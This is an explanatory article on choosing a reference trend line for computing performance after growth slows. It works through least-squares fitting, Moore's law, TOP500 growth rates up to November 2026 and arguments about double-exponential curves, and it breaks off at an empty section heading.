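# Choosing a reference trend line for computing performance after a slowdown

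## Trend lines, growth rates and shortfalls

Computing performance is the rate at which a machine does arithmetic, and engineers usually measure it in floating-point operations per second (flop/s). The TOP500, one of the best-known records of computing performance, has listed the 500 fastest reported computers twice a year since June 1993, according to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*. Its editors rank machines by Linpack performance, the speed at which a machine solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) stresses that only machines with a submitted score can appear.

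The fastest machine on the first TOP500 list reached 59.7 billion flop/s, according to a chart in Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*. The fastest on the November 2026 list, a Chinese machine named LineShine, reached about 2.2 billion billion flop/s (TOP500, 2026). Top performance therefore grew by a factor of about 37 million in 33 years, and for long stretches it grew by a nearly constant percentage each year. People who plan around such growth draw a trend line through past measurements, called the reference line, and judge new measurements against it.

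When growth slows, an analyst has to choose whether to extend the earlier trend line, refit it to the slower recent data, or project from the latest value. Whether progress appears to be on track depends on that choice.

### Exponential growth as a straight line

A quantity that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and on an ordinary chart it hugs the floor and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16, to take the example in the Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Arithmetic vs Logarithmic Line Charts*, so steady doubling plots as a straight line. The algebra is short. If performance starts at P₀ and multiplies by a growth factor g each year, then after t years it is P₀ × gᵗ. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

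log(performance) = a + b × year

Here a is the logarithm of the starting value and b, the slope, is the logarithm of g.

Real measurements scatter around any line, so an analyst needs a rule for picking one. Least squares is the usual rule. For any candidate line, take the vertical distance from each point to the line on the logarithmic scale, square it, and add up the squares; the fitted line is the one with the smallest total. Its slope and starting value have a closed form, with y for the logarithm of performance, t for the year and a bar for an average:

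b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²  and  a = ȳ − b × t̄

The line is fitted to the logarithm of performance, so a machine at half the line's value counts as much as one at double, and a factor-of-two miss in 1993 counts as much as one in 2026. In a fit to raw flop/s, the machines of the 1990s would have almost no influence.

Fitting a fixed trend line is still the standard way to estimate a growth rate. As Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?*, the method assumes that a good or bad year is noise around the line and has no effect on the next year. They think this is the wrong model for technology and prefer one in which shocks accumulate.

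With natural logarithms, a slope of b gives a growth factor g of eᵇ and a doubling time of ln 2 divided by b, or equivalently ln 2 divided by ln g. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, apply these formulas to the chips that do most AI computing. For the best chip of each year, they find that speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 68.7 percent a year, a growth factor of 1.687, and so doubled every 1.32 years.

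Strohmaier and colleagues give three annual growth factors. TOP500 performance grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008, which is a doubling every 1.07 years. Their figure for Moore's law, the trend in chips, is 1.59, or a doubling every 18 months. The performance of the last machine on the list grew by a factor of 1.55 a year after 2008, doubling about every 1.6 years. The doubling times at 1.59 and 1.55 differ by only about a month, but over ten years the first rate gives about 100-fold growth and the second about 80-fold. At 1.91, ten years give about 650-fold growth.

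The slope is easy to confuse with the yearly percentage growth. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, reports that the density of memory chips improved 31 percent a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months." At 31 percent a year, density takes nearly 31 months to double. The two figures roughly agree only if 0.31 is the slope b, in which case the yearly growth was about 36 percent.

### What the line measures

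Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. That number had roughly doubled every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) extended the line to 65,000 components by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) expected the doubling to slow to once every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* gives the law in that form today and adds that cost should barely rise.

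Farmer and Lafond attach the 18-month doubling time to computing speed, which can double sooner than the transistor count because smaller transistors also switch faster. Moore himself told an interviewer in 1997, "I never said 18 months" (Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*). Doubling every two years is a growth factor of 1.41 a year, or 32-fold in a decade, against 100-fold for doubling every 18 months. A series growing by a factor of 1.55 a year is therefore slightly below the 18-month version of Moore's law and well above the two-year version.

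Processor speed can also rise without an increase in the transistor count. Mollick's example is Intel's 486 processor, which better design sped up from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991, all with the same number of transistors.

Linpack is a narrow measure of computing speed. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* forbid computing in lower precision and then refining the answer, although much AI computing uses lower precision. Rankings also depend on the test. In the June 2026 figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine ranks first on Linpack but fourth on a mixed-precision version of the test, at 7.9 billion billion flop/s against 16.7 for the American machine El Capitan. LineShine is first again on HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on memory, with a score that is 1 percent of its Linpack result.

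Price-performance is computing speed divided by the cost of the hardware, and it can grow much more slowly than speed. In the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, the price of the top NVIDIA chips rose 22.7 percent a year while their 16-bit speed rose 68.7 percent. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.37 a year (1.687 divided by 1.227), doubling every 2.2 years, while speed doubled every 1.3 years. In 64-bit arithmetic, which Linpack requires, speed grew only 41.2 percent a year. The same chips therefore yield quite different trend lines depending on the measure. A laboratory can also raise its supercomputer's Linpack score by buying more chips, without improving price-performance.

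### Three lines through one slowing series

A small invented series shows what a slowdown does to a trend line. Suppose someone measures the fastest machine of some kind every two years. Its speed doubles every year until year 6, and from then on every two years. The table sets the measurements beside three lines:

- the earlier line, fitted to years 0 to 6 and extended forward unchanged;
- the whole-series fit, one line through all seven points;
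- the refitted line, fitted only to year 6 and after.

| Year | Measured | Earlier line | Whole-series fit | Refitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | – |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 12.5 | – |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 35 | 64 |
| 8 | 128 | 256 | 100 | 128 |
| 10 | 256 | 1,024 | 283 | 256 |
| 12 | 512 | 4,096 | 799 | 512 |
| 20 (projected) | – | 1,048,576 | about 51,000 | 8,192 |

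The shortfall is how far a data point lies below a reference line. As a ratio, the year-12 machine falls short of the earlier line by a factor of 8 (512 against 4,096) and of the whole-series fit by a factor of 1.6. It does not fall short of the refitted line. In years, the shortfall is the time since the line passed the machine's level. The earlier line passed 512 in year 9, so the machine is three years behind it. The whole-series fit passed 512 a little after year 11, so the machine is about ten months behind that line.

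Either measure can be calculated from the other, because years behind equals the line's doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the ratio. An eightfold gap is three doublings, which is three years on a line that doubles yearly and six years on a line that doubles every two years. A figure in years therefore means little unless the reader knows which line it refers to. It also isn't the time needed to catch up. At its present pace, the machine will take six more years to reach 4,096, and by then the earlier line will have risen another 64-fold.

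The whole-series fit is somewhat suspect. Its growth factor is 1.68, but the series did not grow at that rate in any year. The measurements start below the fitted line, run above it through the middle years and end below it again, which is a sign that one straight line is the wrong shape for the data. In year 8, two years into the slowdown, the measured value is above the line.

If an analyst refits the whole series after each new measurement, each slow point pulls the fitted line down towards itself. The fitted growth factor falls from 1.87 in year 8 to 1.76 in year 10 and 1.68 in year 12. Over those years, the shortfall from the newest fit grows from a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 to 1.6, while the shortfall from the earlier line grows from a factor of 2 to 4 to 8.

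The refitted line shows no shortfall because the analyst fitted it to the slow years, which are perfectly regular in this example. Real data would scatter slightly above and below it. A point on this line means that growth has held its pace since year 6, but it doesn't show how that pace compares with the earlier one.

By year 20 the highest and lowest projections differ by a factor of 128, although all three lines come from the same seven measurements.

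### Describing, forecasting and setting a standard

The right choice of line depends partly on its purpose. A trend line can describe the past, forecast the future or set a standard for judging progress, and Moore's came to do all three. The 1965 plot summarised what had happened since 1959, and its extrapolation to 1975 was a forecast. The line became a standard only after 1975; Mollick quotes Moore as doubting that anybody was planning a business around even that year's forecast. In the 1997 interview Moore called the curve "a self-fulfilling prophecy": companies knew they had to stay on it to remain competitive, so they spent what it took, and the industry drew up road maps for keeping to it.

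A trend line used as a description should pass close to the points it covers, and readers should be able to tell which points those are. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and by Mollick's account the missing chips would have fallen below the line. Mollick found the reason in a later paper by Moore, who wanted to plot the frontier and said that no product of those years came close to the complexity manufacturers could have achieved. Plotting the frontier is defensible, but Robert Noyce, who had co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in 1977 without that explanation, and readers took it for a record of unbroken growth in chips generally.

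A trend line's fit to past data is weak evidence that it will forecast well, because a line can always be fitted afterwards. A better test is how close its forecasts come to later data. Farmer and Lafond test their own method this way on 53 technologies, forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what happened. By this test, Moore's 1975 forecast was partly right. The doubling time did settle near two years, but the slope changed almost at once instead of over several years, because a new kind of memory chip that Moore was counting on failed. As a result, chips had fewer components than he forecast, although the number later grew at about the rate he predicted.

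A standard is different again, because falling short of it does not refute it. A chip maker that misses its road map by two years is late, but the road map may still have been sensible. The relevant questions are whether the faster pace was achievable and worth the cost.

Once growth slows, the line that best describes or forecasts performance may not be the right standard to judge it by. In the invented series, the refitted line best describes years 6 to 12 and may well give the best forecast for year 14, but that doesn't make a doubling every two years the pace engineers ought to meet. If Moore's 1965 line had been extended for a second decade, chips that kept exactly to the 1975 slope would have fallen short of it by a factor of 32 by 1985. Moore gave a reason for the lower slope, which was that designers were running out of wasted space on the chip to reclaim. "Normalising the slowdown"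 means adopting a slower rate as the standard without such a reason.

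## The slowdown in the TOP500 list

The TOP500's editors have drawn trend lines through their list for more than twenty years, so readers can check how accurate each line was. They track the speed of the fastest machine, the speed of the 500th, and the combined speed of all 500. The speed of the 500th machine is the entry level, because a new machine has to beat it to get on the list.

These speeds vary so widely that engineers use several units. A megaflop is a million flop/s. The gigaflop, teraflop, petaflop and exaflop follow, each a thousand times larger than the one before, so an exaflop is a billion billion flop/s.

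### The predictions of 2003

In *Supercomputing*, Strohmaier and Meuer (2003), who had started the list ten years earlier, fitted an exponential curve to each of the three series and extended the curves to the end of the decade. The fastest machine at the time was Japan's Earth Simulator, at 35.9 teraflops. From the curves, they expected a 100-teraflop machine by 2005, when every listed machine would reach at least 1 teraflop, and a petaflop machine towards the end of the decade.

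All three predictions came true. BlueGene/L, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 136.8 teraflops in June 2005. On the same list the 500th machine ran at 1.166 teraflops, up from 0.85 six months before, and TOP500 noted that the new threshold had arrived as predicted. IBM's Roadrunner at Los Alamos reached the petaflop a little early, scoring 1.026 petaflops in June 2008.

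The prediction about the fastest machine depended on one manufacturer's design. In June 2005 another of IBM's Blue Gene machines held second place, at 91 teraflops, and the fastest machine of any other design was NASA's Columbia, at 51.9. Even in November 2005, when BlueGene/L had doubled in size and reached 280.6 teraflops, no other machine had passed 100, according to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005). The prediction about the 500th machine depended instead on hundreds of buyers keeping up the pace.

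Strohmaier and Meuer thought their data confirmed the 18-month version of Moore's law, but the list was growing much faster than that. The entry level, set by the 500th machine, was 422 megaflops in June 1993. At the Moore's law factor of 1.59 a year, it would have reached only about 110 gigaflops by June 2005, a tenth of the actual figure. The predictions worked because they came from curves fitted to the data rather than from Moore's law.

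### The breaks of 2008 and 2013

The June 2008 list gave no sign that a slowdown was starting. TOP500 reported the largest turnover in the project's history, with new machines replacing about 300 older ones in six months. Over the same period, the performance needed to make the list rose from 5.9 to 9.0 teraflops, and the combined performance of all 500 machines rose from 6.97 to 11.7 petaflops. The editors credited quad-core processors, which Linpack uses very efficiently. Refitting the trend line to include this list would have made it steeper.

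The 500th machine then began to fall behind its earlier trend. In June 2014 TOP500 reported that the entry level had grown by 90 percent a year between 1994 and 2008 but by only 55 percent a year since. It stood at 133.7 teraflops. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, by a factor of 1.91 a year, from June 2008, it would have reached about 440 teraflops. In November 2014 TOP500 wrote that the 500th machine "now clearly is on a different growth trajectory than before."

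In their 2015 paper, Strohmaier and colleagues got the annual growth factors of 1.91 and 1.55 by fitting separate lines to the performance of the 500th machine before and after 2008. Over 11 years, the first rate multiplies performance by about 1,000 and the second by about 100. They expected the smaller increase over the next decade. They attributed most of the slowdown to slower growth in the number of processors per machine.

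The speed of the fastest machine kept growing at its pre-2008 rate for another five years. It grew by a factor of 1.91 a year between Roadrunner in June 2008 and China's Tianhe-2, which led the November 2013 list with 33.9 petaflops. The largest machines account for much of the total, so the total also slowed late. Strohmaier (2018) marks two dates, June 2008 and June 2013, on a chart in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, his slides for the June 2018 list. The 2015 paper likewise puts a break in the average speed of all 500 machines at 2013, and the total has the same break because it is 500 times the average.

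Fitting one trend to the whole series hid the second break for a while. Strohmaier and colleagues wanted to know whether Linpack scores had drifted away from the performance of real programs, so they compared each year's fastest machine with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific applications on supercomputers. They found that from 1993 to 2014 performance grew by a factor of 1.89 a year for the machines and 1.85 for the prize winners, which is good evidence that Linpack tracks growth in real use at the top of the list. But the 1.89 is fitted to the whole period, including the year to November 2014, when the speed of the fastest machine did not change.

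In July 2015 The Next Platform (2015) noted that the list's growth was at an all-time low but expected new machines at national laboratories to change the curve significantly at the top of the list within two or three years. One such machine, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led the June 2018 list with 122.3 petaflops. That was 3.6 times the speed of Tianhe-2, but a growth factor of only 1.32 a year over four and a half years.

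Strohmaier's 2018 slides also contain a chart of the list's annual growth, on which he marks the time needed for a thousandfold increase as 11 years, then 15, then 20. Those times correspond to annual growth factors of 1.87, 1.58 and 1.41.

### The exaflop machine

A thousandfold increase every 11 years also implied that the first exaflop machine would arrive in about 2019 or 2020, since the fastest machine had passed a teraflop by 1997 and a petaflop in 2008.

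The Next Platform reported in November 2021 that the list still had no exaflop machine. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, became the first in June 2022, 14 years after Roadrunner and about three years later than on the earlier trend line. That line almost doubles every year, and by June 2022 it had reached nearly 9 exaflops.

The list as a whole showed little sign of picking up when Frontier arrived. ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2022 Our New Systems Analysis Top Shuffle but Little Change* (2022) reported large changes in the top ten but called the rest "a relatively meager new list."

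### The list up to November 2026

The table gives the three series at seven dates. The 1993 and June 2018 figures come from Strohmaier's slides, and the mid-2015 figures come from the 2015 paper. The November 2020 figures for the 500th machine and the total are from TOP500 (2020), and the November 2026 figures are from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026).

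| List | Fastest machine | 500th machine | Total of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflops | 422 megaflops | 1.17 teraflops |
| June 2005 | 136.8 teraflops | 1.166 teraflops | 1.69 petaflops |
| June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | 9.0 teraflops | 11.7 petaflops |
| Mid-2015 | 33.9 petaflops | 165 teraflops | – |
| June 2018 | 122.3 petaflops | 716 teraflops | 1.21 exaflops |
| November 2020 | 442 petaflops | 1.32 petaflops | 2.43 exaflops |
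| November 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | 2.857 petaflops | 19.57 exaflops |

The annual growth factor between two lists is the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, raised to the power of one over the number of years between them. This method uses only the two end points, so an unusual list at either end will distort it, but for the 500th machine the results are close to the fitted factors of 1.91 and 1.55.

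| Period | Fastest machine | 500th machine | Total of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2008 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| June 2008 to June 2018 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| June 2018 to November 2026 | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.39 |

In each of the first two periods, the three series grew at about the same rate. Since June 2018, the performance of the 500th machine has grown far more slowly than the other two series.

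The 2015 refit of the trend for the 500th machine was accurate at first. Extrapolated from June 2008 at a factor of 1.55 a year, it gives 720 teraflops for June 2018, close to the actual 716. A year later, VentureBeat's *Top500 China has 219 of the world's fastest supercomputers* reported that every machine on the list exceeded a petaflop, 14 years after every machine had passed a teraflop. Growth then slowed again. The same line gives 2.1 petaflops for November 2020, when the entry level was 1.32 and TOP500 described the growth curve as flattening. For November 2026 it gives about 29 petaflops, ten times the actual 2.857.

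Strohmaier and colleagues had expected roughly a hundredfold increase over 11 years. In the 11 years and five months from mid-2015 to November 2026, the speed of the 500th machine grew only 17-fold, and that of the fastest machine grew 65-fold.

The 17-fold increase is equivalent to a growth factor of 1.28 a year, but the 500th machine's performance grew by a factor of about 1.63 a year until June 2018 and 1.18 a year after that. Since November 2020 the factor has been 1.14, which means a doubling time of more than five years. Quoting 1.28 as the recent trend averages across the break, just as a fit to the whole series does.

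If the speed of the 500th machine had kept growing by a factor of 1.91 a year after June 2008, the entry level in November 2026 would be about 1.35 exaflops, the speed of Frontier, which is third on the list. The actual 500th machine is slower by a factor of about 470, which puts it nine and a half years behind the earlier trend. Starting the line in June 1993 at the same growth rate reduces that factor to about 360, because June 2008 was an unusually strong list.

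The total, by contrast, has stayed close to its slower pace. At the last of the rates Strohmaier marked in 2018, a thousandfold increase in 20 years, it would have grown from 1.21 exaflops in June 2018 to about 22 exaflops in November 2026. The actual total is 19.57 exaflops, 12 percent lower. Since November 2020 the total has grown by a factor of about 1.42 a year, slightly faster than in the two years before, while growth in the entry level has kept slowing.

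### Why one list gives several growth rates

The fastest machine was 141 times as fast as the 500th in June 1993, 114 times as fast in June 2008 and 171 times as fast in June 2018. It is now 769 times as fast. When the top and bottom of the list grow at such different rates, no single growth rate can describe both.

Between June 2008 and November 2026, the performance of the fastest machine on the list grew by a factor of 1.52 a year, compared with 1.49 for the 50th machine, 1.47 for the 100th and 1.37 for the 500th. The tenth machine had the highest growth factor, 1.57 a year, as its performance rose from 106 teraflops to 435 petaflops. Growth has therefore slowed most near the bottom of the list, and a trend line fitted to the 500th machine exaggerates the slowdown of the machines above it.

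The total depends mainly on the largest machines. The ten fastest accounted for 37 percent of the list's combined performance in June 2018 and half in November 2026. The average speed is now 39 petaflops, which fewer than 100 of the 500 machines reach. A single new machine can therefore noticeably change the total's growth rate. Between November 2025 and June 2026 the total rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops, according to TOP500, and LineShine alone contributed 2.2 of the 3.75 exaflops added. Over the next five months, with no change in the top ten, the total rose by only 4.4 percent.

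The speed of the fastest machine rises in steps, so its growth rate depends a lot on the dates an analyst picks. The speed grew by a factor of 1.91 a year from June 2008 to November 2013, did not grow from then until mid-2015, and grew by a factor of 1.41 a year from June 2018 to November 2026. The growth rate also depends on who submits a score. LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026. If its owners had kept it off, El Capitan would have led the November 2026 list with 1.809 exaflops, and the annual growth factor since June 2018 would have been 1.38. That difference is small, and the estimate of roughly 1.4 is fairly safe over a period this long, though an estimate over two or three years would not be.

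The entry level, which is the speed of the 500th machine, works differently because it rises only when new machines push old ones off the bottom. If nobody submitted a new machine for six months, it would not change, however much chips had improved. In 2003 Strohmaier and Meuer counted about 160 replacements on an average list. The November 2026 list has 27 new machines, the fewest ever, so the machine now in 500th place was at around number 473 in June. The entry level rose by 7.3 percent, compared with about 38 percent every six months on the pre-2008 line.

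A low entry level can therefore reflect slower progress in hardware, but also owners who keep their machines longer or never report the ones they buy. Strohmaier's 2018 slides link the slowdown since 2013 to machines staying in use about twice as long and to the concentration of performance at the top. More recently, much new hardware has gone to AI data centres that do not appear on the list. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. The list's editors also concluded that growth has shifted to those data centres, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

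The growth of the entry level is a poor guide to the growth of computing as a whole. It is a better guide to what a university or a mid-sized company has to buy, or bother to submit, to get on the list. The fastest machines are more useful for judging how large a calculation a national laboratory can run. The total is the right measure of the listed machines' combined capacity, though ten of them supply half of it.

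The choice of series matters as much as the choice of line. If the rates since June 2018 continued for ten years, the fastest machine would become about 31 times as fast and the 500th about five times as fast. Projected growth would differ by a factor of six, even though both projections apply the same rule to the same list.

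## The case for keeping the earlier line

In November 2026, the 500th machine on the TOP500 list was about 470 times slower than the pre-2008 trend implies. Some analysts keep drawing the trend line despite that gap, which others would take as proof that the trend has ended. Those who keep it usually want a standard for judging machines, so they treat a slow decade as a fact about the machines and don't move the line.

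### Why a refitted line cannot show a shortfall

If a standard moves with the thing it measures, it stops registering change. A line refitted by least squares to the slow years has exactly this fault, and a little algebra shows why. Write eᵢ for the residual of measurement i, which is how far the logarithm of performance lies above or below the line:

eᵢ = yᵢ − (a + b × tᵢ)

At the least-squares minimum, the derivatives of Σeᵢ² with respect to a and b are both zero, which gives two conditions:

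Σeᵢ = 0  and  Σtᵢeᵢ = 0

The residuals from a least-squares line sum to zero, so the years used in the fit cannot fall below the line on average, however slow they were. The residuals also satisfy Σtᵢeᵢ = 0, so those years cannot show a shortfall that widens steadily. A slowdown within the fitted years can appear only as a bend, with points below the line at both ends and above it in the middle.

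The 500th machine ran at 0.716 petaflops in June 2018, 1.32 in November 2020, and, according to Tom's Hardware, 2.662 in June 2026 and 2.857 in November 2026. A least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of these four speeds grows by a factor of 1.17 a year. The ratios of the speeds to the line are 0.91, 1.15, 0.98 and 0.98, which multiply to 1, so their logarithms sum to zero. The November 2026 speed is 2 percent below this line and 1/470 of the value on the earlier line.

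The earlier line escapes the constraint because its residuals cancel only over the years before the slowdown. Later machines can land anywhere.

This argument is correct, but it supports less than its proponents usually want. It is an argument against estimating a line from the same data the line will be used to assess. It doesn't favour the oldest line over a newer one fixed in advance and then left alone. The 2015 refit of the entry level, extended unchanged at a factor of 1.55 a year, did reveal the next slowdown, because by November 2026 the actual level was a tenth of the projected one. Defenders of the pre-2008 line need a further reason to prefer it to the 2015 refit.

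### Pauses in a long series

They also argue that computing has slowed before and recovered. The best-known version of this argument is by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. These machines used five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil claims that each kind improves exponentially until engineers exhaust its potential, and that another then takes over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but computing to keep growing.

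The investor Steve Jurvetson, who has extended the chart several times, argues in steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) that the Great Depression, the world wars and recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. Any one technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and in his account these successive S-curves add up to a steady exponential. He plots only the best machine of each period, so a company that falls behind no longer appears on the chart.

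*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) similarly argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential often look like S-curves, but that the resemblance disappears over longer periods. It gives the example of photolithography, the process that prints circuits on chips. Photolithography's performance seemed to flatten, but Henderson concluded in 1995 that the flattening had not lasted.

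Supporters of the earlier line argue that refitting after every slow patch is a mistake that a longer chart would have prevented. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) quotes Jurvetson's remark that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments," and adds that once an analyst allows a second trend, nothing rules out a third. At the entry level of the TOP500, for example, the 1.55 trend that replaced the 1.91 trend lasted only about ten years.

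Some slowdowns have persisted, though. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, describes two. The capacity of DRAM memory chips quadrupled every three years for twenty years, but from 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled once. Hard-drive prices had fallen exponentially for about thirty years, but they rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011, and were still comparatively flat when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote.

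A trend line can also fit well over the long run even if growth slows near the end. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) found that a doubling every 1.3 years matched the processing power physicists could buy for their experiments over three decades. It also reported that the data did not exclude a marked slowdown from about 2010.

### A curve with a shortening doubling time

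Kurzweil's chart did not produce a straight line. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. With C for computing speed per $1,000 and t for the year, Nagy and colleagues write the curve as

ln C = ζ + e^(η + θt)

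where ζ, η and θ are constants that the analyst fits. The slope on a logarithmic chart is θe^(η + θt), which rises every year, so the doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every year.

The LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends the curve to the present. It disputes estimates that price-performance doubles every two to three years, arguing that they come from a short period dominated by graphics processors, when these were on the flat part of their S-curve. On its curve, the doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years and still falling. It projects that computing will be about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential.

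The fit is much weaker evidence than the length of the chart suggests. The author added one recent point, an AMD graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion operations a second and costs $270, and asked readers to take his word that the years from 1995 to 2023 were on trend. When a commenter asked about the method, he replied that he had "eyeballed" the equation to match Kurzweil's curve.

The same commenter could not see how the extrapolation produced a thousandfold gain in seven years. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives a gain of only about 185-fold. A thousandfold gain needs an average doubling time of 0.70 years, so the doubling time would have to fall to roughly half a year by 2030. In Kurzweil's data, it took about half a century to fall from three years to one. The author called his figure rough and said he would be surprised by anything under a hundredfold.

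Another commenter, a former chip designer, used a published list of the cheapest computing available each year. Price-performance rose 100-fold from 1997 to 2003, 100-fold again by 2012, and 100-fold again by 2023, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to about 1.4 and then 1.7. The post's author had claimed that anyone who made ten-year forecasts with an ordinary exponential in the past century would have guessed too low. On these figures, a forecaster in 2003 who extended the trend of the previous six years to 2012 would have guessed too high, expecting a thousandfold gain when the actual gain was a hundredfold.

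Commenters also objected that a double exponential has no theory behind it and that physics limits how little energy a computation can use. The author answered that the chart shows speed per dollar, and that chips can get cheaper even if they stop getting faster. That is true up to a point, but the former chip designer noted that AMD, which makes the card on the chart, earned an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue in 2023. It had little room to cut prices, and cutting margins would improve speed per dollar only once.

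Kurzweil's later data also support these objections. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Over the roughly 18 years to 2023, where his chart ends, that is a doubling every 1.3 years. The yearly doubling he described in 2001 would have produced a gain of about 262,000-fold, or 23 times larger, and his accelerating curve would have required an even larger gain. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. The older curve implied about 10¹⁶ operations a second per $1,000 in 2023, while the AMD card supplies about 8 × 10¹³.

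The new chart starts in 1939, and Kurzweil describes it as "a roughly straight line." Leaving out the slow early machines helps straighten it.

Nagy and colleagues tested the idea of acceleration more carefully on six long series covering storage, bandwidth and calculation, each with and without cost. They rejected a plain exponential in all six. They could not tell whether a double exponential, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, or two straight lines with a break between them fitted best, and they warned that fits to past data do not reliably predict the future. Their data came from a 2006 compilation, so most of the slow years are missing.

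If the long record consists of straight segments, it supports the case for refitting as much as the case against. The computer scientist Jim Gray divided a similar series into three such segments in *What Next?* (1999), with doublings every 7 years, then every 2.3 years, then every year. Each change of rate lasted for decades. Gray's changes were all speed-ups, but someone who accepts them cannot object in principle to a lasting slowdown.

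steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) covers a 10²¹-fold improvement in 128 years. That is about 70 doublings, so the straight-line average is one every 1.8 years, only a little faster than the recent estimates that the LessWrong author considers too pessimistic. The claim that those estimates are far off the trend depends on the accelerating curve, which has fitted the data badly since about 2003.

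### How far behind the supercomputers are

The earlier line can be used to measure how large a slowdown is, even if the old pace never returns. The Next Platform used it this way in November 2025, when it wrote that the biggest supercomputer "should have maybe 8 exaflops" of peak 64-bit performance, that the Top500 list's total should perhaps be twice as large, and that a machine should need more than 10 petaflops to get on the list. The actual leader, El Capitan, had a peak of 2.821 exaflops and a Linpack score of 1.809 exaflops, and the 500th machine was below 2.7 petaflops.

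These figures show the scale of the problem. The Next Platform concluded that returning to the "Moore's Law curve" would take an enormous investment, which a refitted line would not reveal. But the article gives no growth rate or starting date. It says only that the figures follow from trends in a TOP500 chart and that the industry fell off the curve many years ago.

The table gives the growth factor needed to reach the figures by November 2025 from each of two dates on which a line might have left the actual data. It takes the total as 30 exaflops, twice the actual Linpack total of 14.99, and treats 8 exaflops as a Linpack score because the TOP500 charts show Linpack scores. The last row starts from where The Next Platform put its Moore's law line in June 2019: nearly 500 petaflops for the fastest machine, 4 exaflops for the total and 2.5 petaflops for the entry level.

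| Starting point | Fastest machine, 8 exaflops | Total, 30 exaflops | Entry level, 10 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual list, June 1993 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Actual list, June 2008 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| The Next Platform's line, June 2019 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.24 |

No entry is close to 1.91, the growth factor before 2008. If the fastest machine had kept growing at that rate after June 2008, it would have reached about 80 exaflops by November 2025, ten times The Next Platform's figure. The entry level would have been about 700 petaflops instead of 10. Whatever line the article used, it was well below the one Strohmaier and colleagues fitted to the years before the slowdown.

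The bottom row is odder, because an unchanged line would have kept the same slope. The Next Platform wrote in 2019 that its line stood at nearly 500 petaflops that June and would reach an exaflop in September 2020, which is growth of about 1.74 times a year. Extended to November 2025 at that rate, the line gives about 17 exaflops for the fastest machine, 140 exaflops for the total and 88 petaflops for the entry level. The 2025 figures are far lower, so the line must have moved down.

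The probable explanation is that the chart shows a line fitted to the whole series and redrawn as new lists come out. Extended backwards, the 2019 line for the entry level gives about 1.4 gigaflops in June 1993, when the real figure was 0.42, and 5.6 teraflops in June 2008, when the real figure was 9.0. A single straight line fitted to a slowing series would miss in this way, too high at the start and too low in the middle. If the line is being redrawn, The Next Platform's standard has been moving with the performance it measures, though more slowly than a line refitted to recent years would.

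The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on which trend line is used, and the article doesn't say which one it chose. El Capitan is 4.4 times slower than the 2025 figure of 8 exaflops and about 45 times slower than the pre-2008 line. Both gaps can be described as shortfalls against "the trend", so a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell which trend is meant.

### Choosing the fast years

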